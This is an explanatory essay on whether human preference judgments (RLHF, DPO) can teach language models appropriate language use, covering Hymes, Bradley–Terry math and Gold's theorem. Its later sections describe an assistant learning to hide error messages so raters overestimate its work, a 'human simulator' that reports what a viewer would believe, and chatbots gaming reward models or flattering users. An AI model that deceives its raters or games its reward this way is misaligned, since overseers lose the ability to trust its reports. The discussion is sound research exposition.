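# Can training on human judgments give a language model a sense of appropriate language use?

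## What the question asks and the background it needs

In the study of language, appropriateness is the fit between what someone says and the situation, the listener and the purpose. Suppose a woman has to tell three parties that her father has died. To her oldest friend she writes, "Dad died last night. Can you ring me?" To an electrician she has never met, she writes that there has been a death in the family and that she needs to change their appointment. In a statement for the probate court, she writes that the deceased, Peter Hale, died at his home on 8 March 2026. All three messages are grammatical and true. But if she swapped them round, the friend would wonder why she was being so cold, the electrician would be embarrassed, and the court clerk would send the form back because "Dad died last night" gives neither a name nor a date.

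A sentence is grammatical if it is well formed in its language, and true if things are as it describes them. A message can also be appropriate without being grammatical or true. "Gone. An hour ago." is not a full sentence by schoolbook rules, but it may be exactly the right message to a brother. "There was nothing you could have done" may be false but still fitting to tell a widow at a funeral. Linguists have long asked speakers for acceptability judgments, which are intuitive verdicts on whether a sentence sounds right in their language. Speakers can often give these verdicts without any context, but they can't judge whether a sentence is appropriate without knowing who is talking to whom, and why.

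Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft all three of the woman's messages passably. Part of their training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people who compare replies and pick the better one. Linguists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such training can give a model a sense of appropriate language use comparable to a person's intuitive judgment.

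### Appropriateness as something a speaker knows

Linguistics owes its name for this ability to Dell Hymes, an American linguist and anthropologist who coined the term "communicative competence" in 1966. Hymes was reacting to Noam Chomsky, who a year earlier had separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. On Chomsky's division, the woman's choice of words for her friend falls on the side of performance, along with slips of the tongue and lapses of memory. Hymes thought this was a mistake. A competent speaker also knows when to speak and when to keep quiet, what to talk about with whom, and in what manner, and Hymes went to ethnography, the close description of how particular communities live and talk, to find out what such knowledge consists of. (Chomsky had his own use for the notion: as Carchidi recounts in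 *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, he counted appropriateness to the situation among the marks of ordinary human speech.)

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) is a recent account written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. It treats appropriateness as whatever guides people by prescribing or forbidding certain conduct, dress and speech. People act differently with friends, with family and at the office. Among strangers, the standard belongs to the whole community, and no individual can change it alone. Between friends, it depends on their history, so two people may take turns paying for dinner without ever having agreed to. Sanctions hold these standards in place. The paper defines a sanction as any utterance or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, so thanking someone counts as well as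 scolding them.

Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People notice at once when someone gets it wrong, but they cannot state the rule. What is appropriate also depends on the chatbot's job. A writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten, and jokes that suit a comedy-writing tool do not suit a customer-service line. An engineer who wanted to program appropriateness directly would have to write rules that nobody has managed to write for people, which is why asking people for judgments is appealing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, writes that RLHF seems especially useful for intuitions that are, in a borrowed phrase, "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

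### How a chatbot is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the function takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens, from web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other material. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the purpose of pretraining as acquiring "language capabilities".

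The product is a base model, which is poor at conversation because it is trained to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It also tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including, as Coyne notes, harmful and biased ones.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It commonly begins with imitation. People write sample replies to sample requests, and the model trains on these in much the same way as in pretraining, until it reliably answers a request with a reply. Imitation is limited because somebody must write each example, and good writers are expensive. Picking the better of two existing replies takes less time and skill than writing one.

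RLHF exploits that. The model produces two or more replies to the same request, and a rater, a person paid to compare or score replies and usually working under written instructions, ranks them. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely read introduction from 2022, explains that raters rank replies instead of giving each a mark out of ten because people with different values use such scales differently, which makes the marks noisy and hard to compare. Where several raters have seen the same replies, the engineers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It can score any reply, including ones that no rater has seen.

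The chatbot then writes replies to many requests, and the reward model scores them in place of the raters. The training procedure adjusts the chatbot's numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers also add a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from the original model. Hugging Face warns that without this penalty, the process can produce gibberish that happens to get a high score.

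OpenAI brought the method into wide use. According to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, models trained "with humans in the loop" became the default in January 2022 on the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. ChatGPT followed later that year. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons. The term "preference training" covers all of these methods. People are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

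### Three claims inside the question

To credit a model with a sense of appropriateness is to make at least one of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim about behaviour is that people judge the model's replies appropriate. Testing it takes requests, replies and, ultimately, human judges. Leibo and colleagues point out that all judgments of whether an AI system acts appropriately come from people in the end. A fair test is whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, rather than whether it matches a single correct verdict, because people disagree and the same person will want different things from a search engine and a teaching assistant.

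The claim about representation is that a state inside the model carries information about appropriateness, works in situations unlike those in training, and guides what the model writes. Leibo and colleagues apply a similar standard to both humans and machines, writing that socially adept actors must "ascertain and represent" what is appropriate where they operate, and act on it. Good replies alone do not establish that a model has such a representation. It might have picked up a habit of opening with "I'm so sorry for your loss" whenever a request mentions a death, which many raters would like. But that opening would be inappropriate for a pupil asking when Napoleon died, a gardener whose tomatoes have died, or the woman drafting her statement for the court. A model with a usable representation would tell these cases apart and cope with others that no rater had considered. Researchers can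 also alter the model's internal state and see whether its replies change accordingly, a test they cannot run on people.

The claim about understanding is that the model grasps appropriateness as people do. The woman in the example knows what it is like to lose someone and what her friend means to her. She would be ashamed if she got the message badly wrong. She might also decide that some convention of mourning is foolish and break it on purpose, ready to defend her choice if anyone objected. How much of this a being needs before it counts as understanding appropriateness is a philosophical dispute that behavioural tests will not settle.

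The condolence habit shows how a model could behave well for a while with little understanding. A model could also contain accurate information about what suits a listener but be pushed by its training towards something else, such as flattery, just as a tactful person can still be rude. So an engineer who points to satisfied users and a philosopher who denies that the machine understands anything may not be contradicting each other.

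### The worry about verdicts

A rater comparing two drafts of a letter of condolence might wince when one mentions the will in its second sentence, and pick the other. The data set records only which draft won. The drafts also differ in length, in whether they use the dead man's first name, and in many other ways that didn't affect the choice. Thousands of such comparisons will narrow down the possible reasons for the raters' choices, but the model still never receives the sense of appropriateness behind them. The question is why training on these choices should give a model that sense, when a simpler way of predicting them might be enough.

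In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to the kinds of reply that raters statistically seem to like, and a chatbot trained against it for too long learns to get high scores without giving good replies. Karpathy contrasted this with games, where winning is the real objective and looking good to an onlooker is a poor substitute. That contrast has less force for appropriateness, because whether a tone is kind seems to depend at least partly on how people react to it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* recommends using preferences for questions without a right answer, such as which of two tones is kinder. Still, the training data records how a paid rater reacted while imagining the recipient, such as a widow, when the reaction that matters is the recipient's own.

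It is also not always clear whose sense of appropriateness a verdict expresses. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a good rater answers as the company would. They may supply evidence, about facts or about what their community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A rater could honestly give different answers about the same reply when asked "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Coyne finds that developers rarely say which role they intend. When raters extend the designers' judgments, their verdicts may reflect little of their own intuition.

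People also learn a good deal from verdicts without reasons. If nobody can state the rule for how close to stand to someone, then nobody learned it by being told. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) compare RLHF to the nods, smiles and requests for clarification that show a child how an utterance was received. They call it "idealized language feedback" that brings a model closer to a community's norms of language use. They do not claim that it is fully comparable with the social feedback people get, and there are large differences, since a rater's click comes outside any conversation and has no social consequences for the model. Still, the comparison shows why we can't conclude that a model will fail to acquire a sense of appropriate language use just because it gets verdicts without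 reasons. A learner may acquire the sense behind the verdicts if it brings enough to them to work out what they were about. A child who sees a frown, for example, already knows something about other people and their feelings. What a model brings is a factual question, and the answer depends on the rest of its training.

### Whether judgments are all the model gets

The leading chatbots are trained on much more than human judgments, though people often worry that these judgments are all a model has to go on. In 2022, Hugging Face gave about 50,000 labelled comparisons as typical for a reward model. Even if developers now use many times that number, the comparisons are a tiny fraction of the training data, which also includes ten trillion tokens of text. That text presumably includes letters of condolence, advice columns, family quarrels and court filings.

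A language model learns more than grammar from that text. Leibo and colleagues recall a problem from the AI safety literature of 2016, in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set stray phones aside for their owners. Researchers expected this kind of common sense to be very hard to specify. A language model has already learned the distinction from text, so one can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

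Post-training involves more than comparisons. Anthropic trains its models towards a long written statement of the values and conduct it wants from them. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, this statement "plays a crucial role in our training process". Such a document can give reasons, which a comparison leaves out. OpenAI lists material that it and its vendors created for GPT-6 Astra, some of it with experienced professionals, to improve the model on real-world knowledge work. It also lists synthetic data from its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If preference training shaped those models, some human judgments reach the new one indirectly, through text that looks like any other.

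Dropping the "only" makes it easier to believe that a chatbot could have a sense of appropriateness, since it has far more to build one from, but harder to attribute that sense to the human judgments. The companies' documents list what went into training without measuring what each part contributes, so the way to find out is to compare a base model with the same model after preference training.

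## How human judgments become training, and what they leave undetermined

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died last night and asks how to cancel his phone contract. The chatbot writes two replies. The brusque one reads, "Ring the provider and have the death certificate ready." The gentle one gives the same instruction but opens with a sentence of sympathy and adds that the call can wait a few days. A rater picks the gentle reply, and the choice is recorded as one line in a data set. What a chatbot could learn from thousands of such lines depends on how the training procedure uses them, which a few short formulas define.

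### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is all or nothing, but the reward model has to produce scores, which come in degrees. The popular bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

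P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Raters split evenly between replies with equal scores. A reply with a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. So if the gentle reply leads by two points, twelve raters in a hundred will still pick the brusque one. The formula treats those twelve as noise, although some of them may have had a good reason, since a person with forty calls to make may not want sympathy from a machine.

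Nobody can observe the hidden scores. The engineers instead adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

If the reward model scores the gentle reply two points higher than the other reply, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the gentle reply two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the training procedure makes a larger correction.

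In 2017, before the method was applied to chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once developers applied the method to language, the program no longer learned only from an external world such as a game, because in RLHF "the environment is partly social".

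InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI made before ChatGPT, is an early example of this training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they handled sensitive requests. The imitation stage used about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, raters ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the replies. This stage took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

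The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, nearly as well as another rater would have. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

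### From scores to a changed chatbot

Once the reward model can score any reply, the engineers train the chatbot to write replies that make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now assigns to that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets how heavily the chatbot is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Engineers need this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for replies like those that raters saw.

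The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reply's score. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes a brusque reply with probability 0.9 and a gentle one with probability 0.1, and the brusque reply scores 0 and the gentle one 2. Because its score is 0, the brusque reply keeps a weight of 0.9 whatever β is.

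| β | Weight of the gentle reply | New probability of the gentle reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 × e^1 = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.1 × e^2 = 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 × e^8 = 298 | 0.997 |

At β = 1, the chatbot still writes the brusque reply more often than the gentle one, although 88% of raters prefer the gentle one. The gentle reply started at odds of 1 to 9, and the raters favour it by about 7.4 to 1, so multiplying the two gives odds of 7.4 to 9, slightly below even. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that this is exactly how a statistician would update a prior belief in light of evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. How tactful the chatbot becomes therefore depends on its pretraining and the engineers' choice of β, as well as on the raters.

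A reply that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. Real language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, but tiny is bad enough. At β = 1, a reply that starts at one in a million needs a lead of almost 14 points to reach even odds, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a lead that large means that only one rater in a million would choose against it. Raters are also unlikely ever to see such a reply, since they compare what the chatbot writes. In this idealised picture, preference training mostly selects among things that the model could already say. (Actual training is looser. It adjusts numbers that all prompts share, so a lesson from a question about a phone contract can carry over to a letter of dismissal.)

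The same formula leads to direct preference optimization (DPO), the shortcut that does without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round so that it gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The example bears this out. At β = 1 the gentle reply went from 0.10 to 0.45, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.51. The brusque reply went from 0.90 to 0.55, which gives −0.49. The difference is 2, the lead that the example began with. Engineers can therefore treat the chatbot's own shifts in probability as scores and put them straight into the reward model's loss:

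loss = −log σ( β · log( π(winner)/π_ref(winner) ) − β · log( π(loser)/π_ref(loser) ) )

Training on this loss makes winners more probable and losers less so, with the biggest corrections on pairs that the chatbot's implied scores put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and found that it matched or beat the usual RLHF procedure at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single requests. DPO is much simpler than RLHF, but it learns from the same comparisons through the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it can't recover anything the comparisons leave out.

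### What a comparison omits

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the outcome was already 88% predictable, it carries about half a bit. A ranking of nine replies can carry up to about 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders. Even if InstructGPT's raters had ranked nine replies to each of the 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have fitted into about 76 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 12,000-word plain text file. The prompts and replies contain far more information than that, but the raters added only the order. The rankings don't record the reasons for that order, such as that a reply was too cheerful or mentioned money too early.

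Comparisons also don't set a zero point for scores. Suppose the gentle reply scores 7 and the brusque one 5, a gap that means 88% of raters prefer the gentle reply. Subtracting 12 from both scores makes them −5 and −7, but changes neither the gap nor any prediction about what raters will choose. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor which chatbot is best. This is convenient for an engineer whose chatbot has to write something, but it makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot has learned what is appropriate, because a pair of kind replies and a pair of crass ones can produce identical data. Hymes counted knowing when to keep quiet as part of competence, and a person may keep quiet because everything that comes to mind would be wrong.

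Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point for their reward model, so they shifted its scores to make the raters' own sample replies average zero. The shift is the same for all prompts, so it can't show whether the candidate replies to a particular prompt were good or bad. They also asked raters for an absolute judgment, whether a reply was "inappropriate for customer assistant", but they used those answers to evaluate finished models, and the reward model's loss contains only the rankings. Another way to anchor the scale would be to include a polite refusal among the candidates for every prompt, so that raters could show when declining was better than all the other replies.

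*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general theory. A reward function, meaning a rule that assigns scores, is partially identifiable if other reward functions would fit the data equally well no matter how much data there was. This is harmless if all the functions that fit would lead to the same result in a given task. By that test, the missing zero does no harm in choosing between two replies, but it does in deciding whether a reply is appropriate at all.

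Skalse and colleagues show that raters who sometimes waver reveal more than raters who never do. If everyone always picked the gentle reply, nobody could tell whether its score led by half a point or by ten. If 88 in 100 pick it, the lead is two points under the Bradley–Terry formula. The size of the lead determines how far training moves the chatbot. At β = 1, a lead of half a point would raise the probability of the gentle reply only from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas a lead of ten would raise it above 0.999. But the result assumes unlimited data and raters who waver exactly as the formula describes. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons judged by only one contractor each. With one verdict per pair, a reward model can estimate the size of a lead only by pooling cases that it treats as alike, and the verdicts don't show which cases are alike.

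### What a labelled mistake is worth

Comparisons show which response people judged worse, which is information that ordinary speech lacks. Someone who reads ten thousand letters of condolence sees what people write but has to guess what they would never write. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some problems that can't be learned from correct examples alone can be learned when the learner also sees incorrect examples labelled as such.

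Gold treated a language as a set of strings of symbols. A learner knows which languages are possible and receives one item at a time, without end. After each item, it guesses which language the data come from. It succeeds if its guess is eventually right and never changes after that. Gold called this "identification in the limit". He compared two sources of data. A "text" presents only sentences of the language, each at least once. An "informant" eventually presents every string and labels each as belonging to the language or not.

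Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that there are families of languages that no learner can learn from a text alone. Consider a toy family in which the first language allows "I am sorry" and "I am very sorry", the second also allows "I am very very sorry", and each later language allows one more "very". One further language allows any number. Suppose a learner has heard up to five "very"s so far. A cautious learner guesses that the limit is five, and is right if that is the language. But if there is no limit, it will keep raising its guess forever. A bolder learner guesses at some point that there is no limit. If the limit is in fact five, nothing it hears afterwards will correct it, because every sentence with five or fewer "very"s is also allowed in the unlimited language. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. Whatever the learner's strategy,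 someone who knew it could present sentences up to one limit until the learner guessed that limit, then raise the limit by one, and repeat this forever so that the learner never settled on an answer.

An informant removes the difficulty because it eventually presents a sentence with six "very"s and labels it wrong. The learner can assume there is no limit until it meets such a label, then settle on the right number once it has seen the labels on either side of the limit. Gold's results extend well beyond this toy family. According to his abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner with an informant can identify any context-sensitive language, a large class with elaborate grammars, while a learner with a text cannot always identify even a regular language, though regular languages have some of the simplest grammars mathematicians study.

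The theorem applies to more than grammar. Johnson points out that an item can include a description of its context, even "information about appropriate contexts of use". For example, an item might pair the sentence "I'm so sorry for your loss" with the fact that the speaker is addressing a widow. The competing "languages" are then standards of what to say to whom, and a learner that sees only appropriate remarks may be unable to rule out a standard that is too permissive.

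Several recent results agree with this. Karbasi (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reports that a program trained only on correct statements cannot learn to detect false ones for most collections of languages, but that it can for every countable collection once experts add labelled errors. (A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.) *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) considers a learner that is also told whether strings of its own choosing belong to the language. This learner can identify the right language in any countable collection. Its training is a little closer to RLHF, where the chatbot writes the sentences that the rater judges.

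Even so, a rater is a much weaker source than Gold's informant. A reply that loses a comparison is worse than the winner but may still be perfectly suitable. The informant also never errs and eventually covers every string, while InstructGPT's raters disagreed more than a quarter of the time and saw only what the model produced.

Gold's theorem also doesn't show that nobody could learn appropriateness from examples alone. Johnson argues that cognitive scientists have read too much into it. Identification in the limit requires a learner to reach exactly the right language on every possible sequence of examples, including perverse ones that no child would meet, but it sets no deadline. Real learners need only come close on ordinary sequences, though they must do so in a reasonable time. Linguists have long disputed whether children get anything like an informant's labels. A learner also does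 better if it considers fewer possibilities. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites Dana Angluin's 1979 finding that a learner can identify a family of "pattern languages" from correct examples alone.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) require a learner only to reach a point after which every new sentence it produces belongs to the language, without having to identify that language. They proved that this is possible from correct examples alone for every countable list of candidate languages, including lists for which identification is impossible. If this result applied to appropriateness, a model could come to say only appropriate things without ever settling which standard it was meeting, for instance by keeping to remarks that several standards allow. The claim about behaviour could then be true of the model while the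 claim about representation remained in doubt.

### Appropriate, or approved by a rater

The brusque reply would be the appropriate one if the user with the phone contract had also written, thirty messages earlier in the same conversation, that she had been reading condolences all day, couldn't bear any more of them, and wanted plain instructions from then on. But a rater who saw only her last message and the two drafts would have no reason to choose differently and would pick the gentle reply again.

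There are at least two things that a model could learn from raters. It could learn to score replies by whether they are appropriate in the situation, or by whether a rater would approve of the text. The two come apart in only one of these cases:

| What she wrote earlier | What the rater sees | Appropriate reply | Reply the rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about condolences | The whole conversation | Gentle | Gentle |
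| No more condolences, please | The whole conversation | Brusque | Brusque |
| No more condolences, please | Her last message only | Brusque | Gentle |

When the rater sees everything that matters and judges it well, the approval rule and the appropriateness rule fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. When the two rules predict different choices, the data fit the approval rule better. Suppose that ten of a thousand comparisons belong in the last row, and that each rule always scores the option it ranks higher two points above the other. The approval rule predicts every choice correctly, with an average loss of 0.127. The appropriateness rule gets those ten choices wrong, and its average loss is 0.147. A training procedure that minimises the loss perfectly will therefore select the approval rule, which isn't the one the engineers wanted.

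The argument has a well-known precedent in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a false picture in front of the camera. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. So the engineers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

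Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person can tell what happened. Faced with a theft that no viewer could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and fits the data better, just as the approval rule did in the thousand comparisons. If they never do, the two reporters have identical losses, and "it's not obvious which one gradient descent would find". (Gradient descent is the usual procedure for adjusting a model's numbers to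 reduce its loss.)

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved theorems about the same problem in RLHF. In their main example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the rater tends to be optimistic about a log without errors. When raters see only part of what happens, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons leads to behaviour that looks as good as possible to the rater. Where that differs from the best behaviour, the system must be making the rater overestimate its work, giving up some real value to make its work easier to appreciate, or both. Lang and colleagues compare the second to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. A chatbot could do the same to the grieving user. It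 might give her plain instructions but first explain that it is leaving out condolences at her request. The rater would see the reason and approve, but the user would have to read about condolences again.

Lang and colleagues show that engineers can sometimes correct for what raters can't see. In three of their four small tests, a reward model that accounted for the rater's limited view led to the best behaviour, and standard RLHF did so in none. But in some situations the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and an exact model of the rater's beliefs. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so comparing logs cannot show how much the rater would mind the difference. These conclusions also apply to DPO. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes the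 related point that a reward model that scores only the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones, cannot distinguish cases that differ in something hidden.

Showing raters the whole conversation would deal with the phone contract and is worth doing, but it would still leave out some relevant facts. InstructGPT's raters couldn't see where a reply would eventually appear. At first they also marked whether replies were potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Users know more about their own situations than any rater does, but they sometimes approve of unsuitable replies, for example because the replies flatter them.

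A scoring rule that is slightly wrong on the training data can do more damage later, because the chatbot learns to find replies with high scores, and these may be the replies for which approval and appropriateness differ. For that reason *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that accuracy on comparisons kept back for testing does not guarantee good results after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned score into a part that reflects whether a reply is acceptable and a part that reflects some irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. It gives an example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable replies even though the score looked predictive in training.

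### Why the learner's own leanings decide

When two rules fit the data equally well, a learner's choice between them has to depend on something other than the data. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to arrive at some hypotheses sooner than others. Every learner that generalizes beyond its examples has one. A person who sees 2, 4, 6 expects 8, although infinitely many other rules fit. The philosopher Saul Kripke used a version of this puzzle to challenge the idea that anyone, human or machine, follows one definite rule. Skalse and colleagues note that if a learned reward function is used in an environment very different from the one that supplied the data, its outputs depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

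Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to give a model the right bias. One is to penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to model how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the size of the dictionary depends on how far the AI's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, finding "the diamond" among them may require a more complicated reporter than imitating a person does. Penalizing slow reporters runs into a similar difficulty, though they thought it more promising. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable. These are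 deliberately worst-case arguments, which show that each training method could fail but not how often it would.

There are reasons to expect a chatbot to do better at learning tact. Whether a remark is appropriate depends partly on how people take it, whereas the diamond is either in the vault or not, whatever anyone believes. The approval of a rater who knew everything relevant would therefore be good evidence that a remark was appropriate, and perhaps close to what being appropriate means. The model's concepts may also need little translation into human ones, because a language model learns them from human writing. Christiano and colleagues allow that such models may use mostly the same concepts as people.

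To predict which reply a conscientious rater will choose, a model has to judge which reply would be appropriate if the situation were only what the rater's screen shows. The approval rule, fully worked out, therefore contains a sense of appropriateness and applies it to the wrong set of facts. A model that had learned this rule would be able to respond well to someone who was tired of condolences, but it would fail the user because it had learned to ignore anything a rater couldn't see.

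A more serious alternative is that the model learns a cruder rule, such as "add sympathy whenever somebody mentions a death". This rule requires no model of the rater or the user, and it would predict most choices between replies like the two about the phone contract. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when InstructGPT hedged its answers to simple questions, because they had told raters to reward modesty about what one knows. Comparisons can rule out a crude rule if they include cases where it fails, such as a pupil's question about the death of Napoleon, but somebody has to think of those cases or come across them.

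How easily a model learns any of these rules depends on what it has learned before the first comparison. The reward model for InstructGPT was a language model pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained to imitate sample replies, with its last layer changed to produce a score. If comparisons were free of error and each ruled out half the remaining candidates, twenty would be enough to single out one rule from a million. So a few thousand comparisons might well be enough to pick out a subtle standard if the model had already formed it in pretraining. Otherwise, the model would learn whichever cruder rule came closest.

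## What models learn about usage before and besides human judgments

Human writing includes both appropriate remarks and people's reactions to inappropriate ones. In a family novel, an uncle brings up the will at the graveside and his sister hisses, "Not now, Frank. She's only just buried her father." An advice columnist explains to a reader why a breezy text to a bereaved colleague went down badly. Passages like these contain a remark, its setting, the disapproval it met and often the reason for that disapproval. Unlike Gold's "text", which held only correct examples, real writing includes tactless remarks. No engineer has labelled them, but other people on the page often show that they were inappropriate. A model that has to predict the sister's rebuke will do better if it has learned what was wrong with her brother's remark.

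Pretraining probably exposes a model to far more human verdicts on speech than any team of raters could supply. Post-training then adds several kinds of material besides raters' comparisons. Here is what each kind might contain about the user who asked how to cancel her late father's phone contract:

| Material | What it might contain | Does the model see a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Letters of condolence, and quarrels over tactless ones | Often |
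| Sample replies | One good reply to her message | Only if the reply explains itself |
| Raters' comparisons | The gentle reply beat the brusque one | No |
| AI comparisons | The same result, from a model that applies written principles | No, though the judge did |
| Rubric scores | Points for correct instructions and for a kind word | Only indirectly, through the points |
| Written principles | A passage on being kind without lecturing, and why it matters | Yes |

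### A thousand sample replies

To find out how much of a chatbot's ability comes from pretraining, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept post-training as small as they could in *LIMA*. They trained a base model with 65 billion parameters to imitate 1,000 sample replies, without using comparisons between replies or a reward model. Three quarters of the samples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

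Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with other chatbots' replies. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

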